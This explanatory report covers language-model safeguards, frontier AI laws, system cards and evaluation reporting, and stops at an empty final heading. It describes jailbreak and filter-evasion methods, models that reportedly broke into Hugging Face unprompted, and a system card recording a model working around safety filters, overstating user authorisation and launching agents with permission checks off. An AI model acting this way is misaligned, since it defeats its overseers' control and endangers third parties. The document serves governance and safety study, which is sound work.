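# Technical Safeguards and Governance for Language Models: Documentation, Evaluation Reports, Access Rules and Incident Response

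## What technical safeguards do and what they leave to governance

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code in reply to requests in ordinary language. Many now also operate other software to open files, send email and run the code they have written. Most people use them for everyday tasks such as letters and spreadsheets, but a few want help breaking into a network or making a weapon. The companies that train the models try to prevent such misuse with technical measures called model-side safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for abuse.

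Model-side safeguards sometimes fail, and even those that work don't determine who may use a powerful model, who is told when a filter fails, or who is responsible for any damage. Governance instruments are the rules, documents, procedures and duties that settle these questions, such as a published test report or a legal duty to report an accident. Following one harmful request through a chatbot shows fairly precisely where the technical safeguards stop.

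### One request, step by step

A user asks a chatbot for working code that exploits a known flaw in a certain mail server. The user might run that server and want to test it before criminals do, or might be one of those criminals, and the request would be worded the same way in either case.

The model's developer, the company that trained it, prepared for this kind of request months earlier through refusal training. The developer gives the model many harmful requests together with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining, and adjusts the model's parameters until refusal becomes the likely reply. This training produces a tendency to refuse, not a list of banned topics inside the model. The tendency is strong for requests that resemble the training examples and weaker for requests that differ more from them. The model also has access only to the conversation and whatever information the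 product supplies, so it usually cannot check a user's claim such as "I administer this server".

A user who wants the code anyway can look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list the usual kinds: role-play, switching languages, encoded text, strings of characters added to the prompt, and persuasion over many turns. They trace these to the model's training to follow instructions and to the ambiguity of ordinary language, neither of which a developer can simply remove. Long conversations also erode safety training, even when nobody intends an attack, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

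Some products have an input filter that checks the prompt before the model responds. The filter may be a list of patterns or a second, smaller model that classifies text. It works from the prompt alone, so its result is a guess about how the model will answer. Attackers evade pattern matching by changing the script, formatting, Unicode characters or word breaks while preserving the meaning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that filtering by wording is fragile on its own. They recommend converting the text to a standard form first, classifying it by meaning, and applying further controls after the model has replied.

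An output filter, one of those later controls, can detect exploit code in a reply even when the prompt was disguised, unless the user also asked for the reply in a cipher. But the filter cannot establish whether the code works or what the user will do with it. A patient user can also request innocent-looking functions one at a time, days or weeks apart, and assemble them outside the system.

Filters also flag harmless requests, and when harmful requests are rare, most flags can be wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter makes 95 correct flags and 9,999 mistaken ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. A stricter setting might catch a few of the five harmful requests that got through, but also block thousands more students and system administrators.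 Choosing a setting means deciding how to weigh the harm from missed requests against the burden on legitimate users, and by default the developer makes that decision.

Monitoring can detect a job split across many requests because it tracks activity over time. An account that sends four hundred variants of one question in a night stands out, even if no single variant would. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat users who adjust each attempt to the last response as a separate kind of attacker, and they pair this attacker with two defenses, query limits and detection of unusual patterns. However, much monitoring happens after the reply has gone out, too late to block it. Monitoring also covers only the developer's own service, and the same person may hold accounts with other companies.

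The last safeguard is account action, in which the developer warns the user or slows, suspends or closes the account. Suspending or closing the account stops further requests but does not remove the code already on the user's disk. A banned user can also open a new account or switch to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When the model runs on the user's own machine, the developer cannot monitor its use or close an account, and the user can leave out the filters. The user can also weaken the model's refusals through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training.

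This sequence assumes that the danger comes from the account holder, which is less and less a safe assumption. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model later reads on behalf of somebody else, so suspending the account would punish the victim. Jailbreaks can also do more harm when the model can act, since one that gets a chatbot to print something offensive may get an agent to delete files. Sometimes the model itself exceeds its limits. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports OpenAI's confirmation in July 2026 that two of its models had, on their own and outside their test environment, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This is called a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator.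 Screening prompts for malicious users offers little protection against such incidents.

### What better filters would not settle

Even if engineers improved every step above, four questions would remain open. One is whether anyone outside the company can verify that the safeguards work. If a developer announces that its filter stops 99% of attacks, an outsider cannot tell which attacks that figure covers, how hard the attackers tried, or whether the filter now running is the one the developer tested. System documentation and evaluation reports put such claims on record, and outside testing and audits check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies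 the power to check it. But a full description of a filter also helps people trying to get around it, so the state laws let companies redact passages for security reasons.

A more accurate classifier will not separate the administrator from the criminal, because both sent the same sentence. Telling them apart takes information from outside the conversation, such as proof of identity or of an employer, and someone must then judge how much risk the administrator's convenience is worth. Access rules deal with both. A developer can release a model in stages, or offer trusted access, which gives verified users abilities withheld from the general public. Governments may review a model or suspend access to it. A safety framework, the developer's published policy on which test results require which protections, connects these decisions to the results.

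Monitoring may record the exploit code leaving the developer's systems, but after such a failure people still have to decide whether to switch something off, which customers to warn, and whether to tell a competitor whose model may have the same vulnerability. Incident response is the developer's internal procedure for making these decisions. Incident reporting informs authorities and other companies, which would otherwise learn of failures only by chance. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog post, according to 高.

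Responsibility is the hardest of the four to assign. Suppose the code works and an intruder copies a hospital's patient records from its mail server. The developer trained the model, another company built the chatbot and may have loosened a filter, and the hospital had not installed the update that fixes the flaw. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told 高 that a single clear line of responsibility is unlikely, and that application providers, the suppliers of the underlying technology and governments will have to share it. Safety frameworks and accountability rules are meant to assign at least some duties in advance, but they do not settle who is responsible. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, expressly allows a large developer to argue that somebody else caused the harm.

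### Who knows what

Part of the difficulty is that the developer and the deployer know different things about a model. The developer has the training history, the filter designs, the unfavourable test results and the logs of its own service. A deployer, which builds the model into a product or uses it inside an organisation, knows what the model is for, which files and tools it can reach, and how people normally use it in that setting. A hospital can tell that a question about lethal doses came from a pharmacist on shift, while the developer may have only the question.

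Evaluators are specialists, often from outside the company, who test models. They find out how well a safeguard withstands a determined attempt to break it by someone with no stake in its passing, but only within the access the developer allows. Regulators can compel answers and compare confidential reports from rival companies, which none of the rivals can do. But regulators are short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to take effect.

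Affected third parties never used the model. In the example, they are the hospital and the patients whose records the intruder copied. They may be the first to know that something went wrong, but because they have no contract with the developer and no access to its logs, they may be the last to learn why. Lawmakers have paid them some attention. All three US state laws described below require an agency to accept incident reports from the public, and the EU has opened a complaints tool to any person or company.

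Scholars disagree about whether developers' share of the knowledge is enough to manage the risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that it is not, because harm arises from the interaction between a model, the organisations using it and the services around them, so making one component less hazardous may not reduce harm. The essay compares this to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the levee failure led to a $14.5 billion flood control system although depleted public services had also contributed to the deaths. This analogy does not measure how much harm a better filter would prevent. The essay adds that firms lack independence when they monitor themselves, and that their routines can screen out the information about risk that regulators seek. It also cites scholars who argue that leaving risk management to companies is the only realistic course because companies have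 so much more expertise and money than the state. It replies that the companies' expertise is necessary but insufficient, and that deployers should assess the risks of particular uses.

Howell (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in the most advanced models, and that developers cannot and should not manage risk alone. The four bodies of law that recur throughout this subject nevertheless begin with the developer.

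### Four legal regimes

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 are state laws passed in the absence of a federal one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that they follow the same template and share much of their wording. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set, with transparency from California, incident reporting and an oversight office from New York, and independent audits from Illinois. This describes each law's emphasis, since California also requires incident reports. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the three laws and defends their common approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

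All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers carry most of the duties, but smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about new models and report critical safety incidents.

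The laws address catastrophes, which they define as single incidents of certain listed kinds that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attack on the mail server doesn't count, however much damage it does, because a person directed it and the definition includes a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

The texts of these laws have changed, so older summaries can mislead. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026. The replacement set the start date at 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on the same day but delays the safety framework and audit requirements for another year. California's figures may also change,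 because AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a database copy of the law as enacted, includes a yearly review of the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act applies more broadly than the state laws. It covers providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, and these providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* contrasts the states' 10^26 with an EU figure of 10^25. The EU figure marks the tier for models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. The basic duties start at a lower level.

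An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the duties for models or the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. Three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office, the European Commission body in charge, sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

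| Regime | Who is covered | Threshold | Duties begin | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Over 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
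| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Same as California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | As each duty begins |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with Code of Practice | Providers of such models on the EU market; signing the Code is voluntary | 10^25 operations for the systemic-risk tier; basic duties begin lower | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

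## System documentation: model cards, system cards and what they must record

All four of these regimes rely on documents that developers write about their own models, a practice that predates the laws. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short form to accompany a trained model, so that engineers using the model would know its purpose, how well it performed and where it failed. Members of that team later moved to Hugging Face, which made the card a text file stored next to each model's parameters, as Chae, Kim and colleagues recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

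A chatbot contains much more than a trained model, and a second kind of document, the system card, covers the rest. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major models, and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose. California requires a published report for each new frontier model and accepts a system card as that report.

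### Why the model alone is the wrong unit

Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine, which needs wheels and steering to go anywhere. Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 shows how much the parts around a model matter. The company released one set of trained parameters under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everybody, has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted users, relaxes some of those filters. A card that covered only the parameters would be identical for both, although an intruder would get far more help from Mythos.

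The settings used in testing also matter. In a card for its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting it offers, because most use happens there, and capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but customers who run the model at the highest setting have capability results for that setting and no safety score.

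### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Its parts serve different readers, so few people need to read all of it.

**Intended use.** Anthropic states who may use each version and points to its policy on prohibited uses. A prospective buyer uses this part to decide whether its purpose is allowed and whether to apply for vetted access. A firm that tests its clients' networks would learn that any user can have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but that the model's filters still block some legitimate security work. It would also learn that Anthropic had opened vetted access for the life sciences but not yet for cybersecurity, where it promised access "in the near future".

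The **training summary** takes less than a page. Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models). It says that its web crawler respects site owners' instructions and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. Site owners can use this to decide whether to block the crawler, and deployers can decide whether their product needs a search tool for recent events. The summary is of little use to a copyright lawyer because it doesn't identify the datasets or the models that generated the synthetic data. The previous version, Fable 5, has a long card, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

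**Capabilities.** Buyers use ordinary capability scores to compare products. Scores for dangerous abilities matter more to safety staff and regulators, who have to decide what protection a model needs. Anthropic defines two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it significantly helps someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher level if it replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower level and judges that it falls short of the higher.

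Part of the evidence comes from specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. The chemists disagreed sharply. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0. A regulator who saw only the verdict "below the threshold" would miss that disagreement.

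The safeguards listed for biology include real-time filters, controls on who gets exemptions, payments for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the parameters. For cybersecurity, Anthropic says it set the filters cautiously and that they will block some harmless requests, fewer than Fable 5's did at launch but more than the filters on its Claude Opus 5 model. An engineer can use this to judge whether a product could tolerate the interruptions or should run on Opus 5.

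Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic estimates that these events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or 100 per million. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. The model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify, such as "I administer this server". Deployers need the system card's record of these failures to decide which files an agent may access and which actions a person must approve.

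**Release decision.** Anthropic concludes that its protections make the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe low but "still not negligible". After incidents during cybersecurity tests, it also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". Regulators and auditors will need other documents to compare this reasoning with the company's safety framework, because the fuller argument is in a separate risk report. That report covers all of Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, nearly seven weeks before this model came out, and its public file has "Redacted" in its name.

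### What the laws require in writing

California's SB 53 requires much less than Anthropic wrote. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also publish their safety framework, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months by default, only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That summary is exempt from California's public records law.

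A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The trade-secret exception is the broadest, since a company can apply it to almost anything about how it builds a model.

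New York's RAISE Act, in its replacement text, follows the same pattern. It requires developers to publish a framework and to release a public report with each new model, and it allows redactions. Developers submit confidential filings to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU, by contrast, relies on documents that mostly stay out of public view. Companies that sign the Code of Practice fill in a Model Documentation Form on the model's properties, distribution, uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. The form marks which items go to businesses that build on the model and which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Providers must keep old versions for ten years. For a model with systemic risk, the provider also sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release. The provider publishes a summary of that report only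 where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out whatever would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. However, the AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, which SB 53 does not.

Many open-weight models fall outside both the EU and California rules. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's documentation duties generally do not apply to models released under free and open-source licences unless the models carry systemic risk. They add that California's computing threshold excludes most open-weight models, since only a few known models, all closed, have passed it or seem likely to pass it.

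### Making a vague claim checkable

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule would be hard to enforce against the sentence "the model has strong cyber safeguards", because almost any test result is compatible with "strong". The entry below replaces that sentence, using an invented model and invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model K 2.3, parameters fixed on 4 October 2026, filter build 118 |
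| Configuration | Public service, default reasoning setting, input and output filters on, no tools |
| Test | An outside team made 400 requests for working exploit code, pursuing each for up to 20 turns; the developer also ran 1,000 ordinary requests from system administrators |
| Result | Safeguards stopped 388 of the 400 attacks (97%) and wrongly blocked 31 of the 1,000 ordinary requests (3.1%) |
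| Known gap | Nine of the 12 successful attacks began as requests for debugging help; nobody tested attacks split across accounts, or the looser filters for verified users |
| Owner | Head of cyber safeguards, with a contact address |
| Update trigger | New parameters, a new filter build, added tools or a confirmed jailbreak; otherwise every 90 days |

A hospital that lets Model K run code can see that the entry does not cover its case, because the test used no tools. A verified customer can also see that the entry does not apply, because nobody tested the filters used for verified customers. When the developer installs filter build 119, the entry expires, and a named person has to replace it. The line on known gaps would help an attacker as much as a customer, so a developer could reasonably leave the debugging trick out of the public version and keep it in the copy for regulators.

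Published cards already include some of these lines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its jailbreak tests attacked the model without the filters that protect the public product, and that half the prompts in its fixed test sets came from an attacking model that had played no part in generating the training data. The configuration line matters particularly for Astra, because a reader who took its cyber rating to describe the ordinary product would overestimate what users can do. OpenAI rates the model's cyber abilities "Critical", its term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, given the right tools and access. But before the launch, OpenAI announced that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers.

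### How documentation breaks

The most common problem with system cards is that they go out of date. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. Six days later it clarified the alignment section and removed a chart that it considered confusing. On 22 September it corrected the scores on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong settings, and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for updated versions of both, followed on 7 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered new versions of Astra and Sol on 17 November.

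A clinic that saved the Astra card on launch day therefore has the wrong health scores, and a company that uses "Sol" has to work out which of three documents describes the model it uses. Readers can reconstruct this history only because OpenAI dates its changes. Anthropic also dates its changes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected figures that used the name Mythos instead of Fable and replaced its description of an early version of one safeguard.

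Readers cannot check some of the claims in model cards. Chae and colleagues found that open-weight cards often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what anyone tested or what kind of attack made the safeguards fail. Frontier cards have subtler problems. In one passage of the September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", and in another as a version that "has no safeguards". Those are different test conditions, and a result labelled "Mythos 5.1" could come from either. Several of the biological tests used yet another variant, an earlier snapshot without the training to refuse harmful requests, though Anthropic identifies the tests that used it.

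Publicly known security flaws in software get standard numbers, so anyone can look up whether a given version still has a particular flaw. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose similar numbers for safety hazards in AI systems, which a system card would list as developers fix them. A deployer who has read about a jailbreak could then check whether its own version is still vulnerable. This may work less well than it does for software, because a programmer can remove a faulty line of code, whereas training against a jailbreak only makes refusal more likely, and a reworded prompt may bring the problem back.

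### Open-weight models and their missing history

Open-weight models have a further problem, which Chae and colleagues call hidden heritage. Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on answers collected from a closed commercial model, and uploads the result. Another small company fine-tunes that version for medical questions, and a hospital installs it. The hospital cannot tell whether the model's refusals to answer questions about overdoses came from the original developer, the commercial model or one of the two small companies, or whether the last round of training damaged them. Each uploader may have copied the previous card or written a new one that leaves out the model's earlier history.

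Chae and colleagues studied what cards disclose for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for safety-related words in twelve categories drawn from a US government risk profile, and recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable-use policy. They found a card for 498 models, safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%), a licence for 425 (85%) and an acceptable-use policy for 106 (21.2%). Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more of the safety vocabulary than Alibaba's Qwen.

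These numbers probably overstate how much the cards disclose. The search terms for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include any word that begins with "capabilit", and those for information security include "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions "state-of-the-art capabilities" would therefore count under both headings, which are the two most common, at 256 and 288 models. The study is good evidence that disclosure is patchy and follows company habit, but weaker evidence that half of these cards discuss weapons.

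Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models. The uploader names the base model and every other model used to generate training data, serve as an example to imitate or score answers. The uploader also records who or what supplied the feedback in safety training, and reports how the model responded to a direct harmful request, the same request as role-play, and a request that escalates over several turns. The card includes the success rate of jailbreaks and the least effort needed to remove the safeguards. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more informative. Anyone who modifies the model must repeat the safety tests instead of copying the old card.

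The scheme is voluntary, and an uploader can tick "unknown" for much of a model's history. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could reward complete cards with badges or better visibility, and that digital signatures could keep a card attached to its model as copies spread. They leave to future research whether any of this reduces misuse. Under their template, uploaders would also publish the most effective way around a model's safeguards. A developer would probably redact that for a closed model. The case for secrecy is weaker for an open-weight model, because attackers can experiment on their own copy, but the card would still save them time.

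### A school that wrote its own cards

Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences, found vendors' documents of little use in deciding what its students should have access to. In *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, Huijts and Suilen (2025) describe the alternative they built there, a single entry point to many companies' models. 300 people used it over six months. Each model has a card with twelve parts. Most parts condense information that the vendor scatters across system cards, privacy policies and terms of service, but some contain information no vendor would include, such as which rival models could do the same job and who at the school may use the model.

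Students did not have to read the cards. The first time a student selected Claude Sonnet 4, which ran only on US servers, a window blocked the chat until they had ticked separate boxes about where the data would go, the undisclosed training data, the likelihood of invented answers and the cost. The window had no button to accept everything at once, and anyone who declined went back to the list of models. The more sensitive models stayed hidden until staff approved a request explaining the intended use.

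So the cards did control use, at least by making people stop and tick boxes. Decisions about access were much looser. Huijts and Suilen admit that a small technical team judged requests case by case, without documented criteria, and kept the record in email. The team added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release, partly to show how quickly it could update the platform. They recommend that an authorised body decide from a card written beforehand, but only for a future, larger version. They have also yet to test whether the boxes lead students to choose better. The pilot shows that an institution can make documentation a working control on use, though the evidence comes from the people who built that control.

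### The objection that cards are publicity

Huijts and Suilen argue that the cards vendors publish satisfy regulators, support "brand protection" and put legal defensibility ahead of helping anyone make decisions. The criticism has some merit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November card, skips much of the document, treating it as material that must be included in case something goes wrong. Researchers use "safetywashing" for disclosures and scores that make a company look careful without making its models safer.

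Chae and colleagues reply with two suggestions for making selective disclosure harder to sustain. The more convincing one is independent audits and checks by the hosting platform. The other, requiring the card to agree with the licence and the acceptable-use policy, is not much of an obstacle, since the same company writes all three.

Recent cards include admissions that a company seeking only publicity would be unlikely to volunteer. In September, Anthropic reported that its new model was less honest under pressure than its recent ones, and two days later OpenAI reported that its new model had become harder to monitor. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh reader, credits OpenAI for plainly reporting that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak in some tests. These admissions are useful to deployers whatever the motive, and a knowingly misleading one could now bring a penalty in California. They do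 not show that a card is complete, because the developer chose which weaknesses to look for and which to report, and a reader who has only the card cannot identify what was left out.

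## Evaluation reporting: what a reader needs in order to trust a test result

A safety claim based on a test depends on what the testers measured, how hard they tried to draw out the ability, whether safeguards were on, what they compared the result with, and what they concluded from it. A reader who looks for these five things in a system card will notice when one is missing, though no reader can list everything else the card leaves out.

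In a British government report dated 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before and after release, described setting three OpenAI models to attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of them compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. Thesis9's article on the report, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These counts alone don't establish that any subscriber can now take over a company's network, for reasons that AISI itself published.

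### From a test to a safety claim

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. In earlier ranges, its staff planted a weak route for models to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, which they built with input from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and put through an expert security review. If AISI had not reported this, a reader could have dismissed the result as a model finding a planted weakness.

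Other disclosures make the result less alarming. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the runs don't show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access. AISI had acknowledged the same gap in its earlier ranges, which also had no penalty for setting off an alert. The gap may matter a lot. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack simulations but only 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those evasion challenges resemble hiding from a security team, Zero Energy did not test a skill at which the new model had barely improved.

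RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders, partly because passive targets may soon be too easy to reveal differences between strong models. The researchers also saw one AI model build on progress another model had already made on the same target. A careful report would therefore state whether the testers reset the network between runs.

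AISI also disclosed that a setup error in the range had let the models reach more of the company's internal systems from the start than planned. The models had no login credentials, but AISI treats them as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The runs therefore show that models could take over a network from inside, but not whether they could have got in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

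A benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, can also mislead a reader who doesn't know where the tasks came from. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those flaws may have been in the models' training data, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that one, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. A reader who saw only the first score would have no reason to suspect that memory had helped. The gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of memory precisely, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

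Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra time, repeated tries and sometimes fine-tuning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites research in which single elicitation techniques raised benchmark scores enough to rival much larger models. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts.

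The same problem affects comparisons between models. The Decoder reported on an AISI study in which open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on one cyber range. AISI noted that it had not tuned its tests for the open models and might have slightly underestimated them, so a government that planned its defences around a seven-month gap could have less time than it expected.

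Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. AISI had the cyber safeguards disabled. Safeguards-off testing is a way to learn what a model could do for someone who had got past its protections. The abstract of the full paper, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards. A reader without these facts would take the result as evidence about the public product.

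The opposite omission, publishing only results with safeguards on, is more dangerous. A model that refused the questions looks like one that couldn't answer them, and one good jailbreak can make the finding worthless. In its biological tests of Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. This gives a cautious upper limit, but it also means a model can get a higher danger score just by refusing more often. Removing the safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's maximum capability either. McCaslin and colleagues mention an older OpenAI model whose protected version beat the unprotected one on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its performance.

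Comparisons can easily mislead. Some news coverage compared the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. As Thesis9 objected, that compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need skilled people to attack the same network from the same foothold. The fastest run is also a poor basis for comparison because it cost about $50, while the median successful run cost about $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

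The last step is inferring what the model can do from the test results. Irregular wrote in September that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December AISI reported that the same model, Astra, had beaten a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because the teams used different targets and Irregular described only what it had observed. But if someone had shortened Irregular's sentence to "Astra cannot attack hardened targets", AISI's result would have contradicted it.

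OpenAI made a similarly limited statement while Astra was still in development, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber ability. That is much weaker than demonstrating the ability, and AISI's result provides some of the missing evidence. A model can qualify as Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. AISI considers that the Astra models did this, and it describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

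### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Zero Energy tested what the models could do. Reports often mix such results with claims about what a model tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI published figures of all three kinds for GPT-6 Astra. Without production safeguards, the model showed its ability by succeeding on 42.4% of ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits. To measure tendency, OpenAI built a test after the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Astra did so in 0% of cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. To show how well the safeguards hold, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

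None of these figures can replace another. A model that never exceeds its authority may still write an exploit for a criminal, and refusing every criminal does not guarantee that a model will stay within its authority when working for an honest user. Unreliable safeguards do little harm on a model too weak to help anyone, but that is no longer true when the developer uses the same safeguards on a stronger model.

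OpenAI's system card for Astra covers the three subjects separately, under preparedness, alignment and robustness. The launch announcement separates them less clearly. It calls Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model" and compares Astra's 0% with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards", a condition the sentence applies only to Sol. If Astra was tested with production safeguards on, some of the improvement would come from the safeguards rather than the model's own tendencies.

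### What a clean run can show

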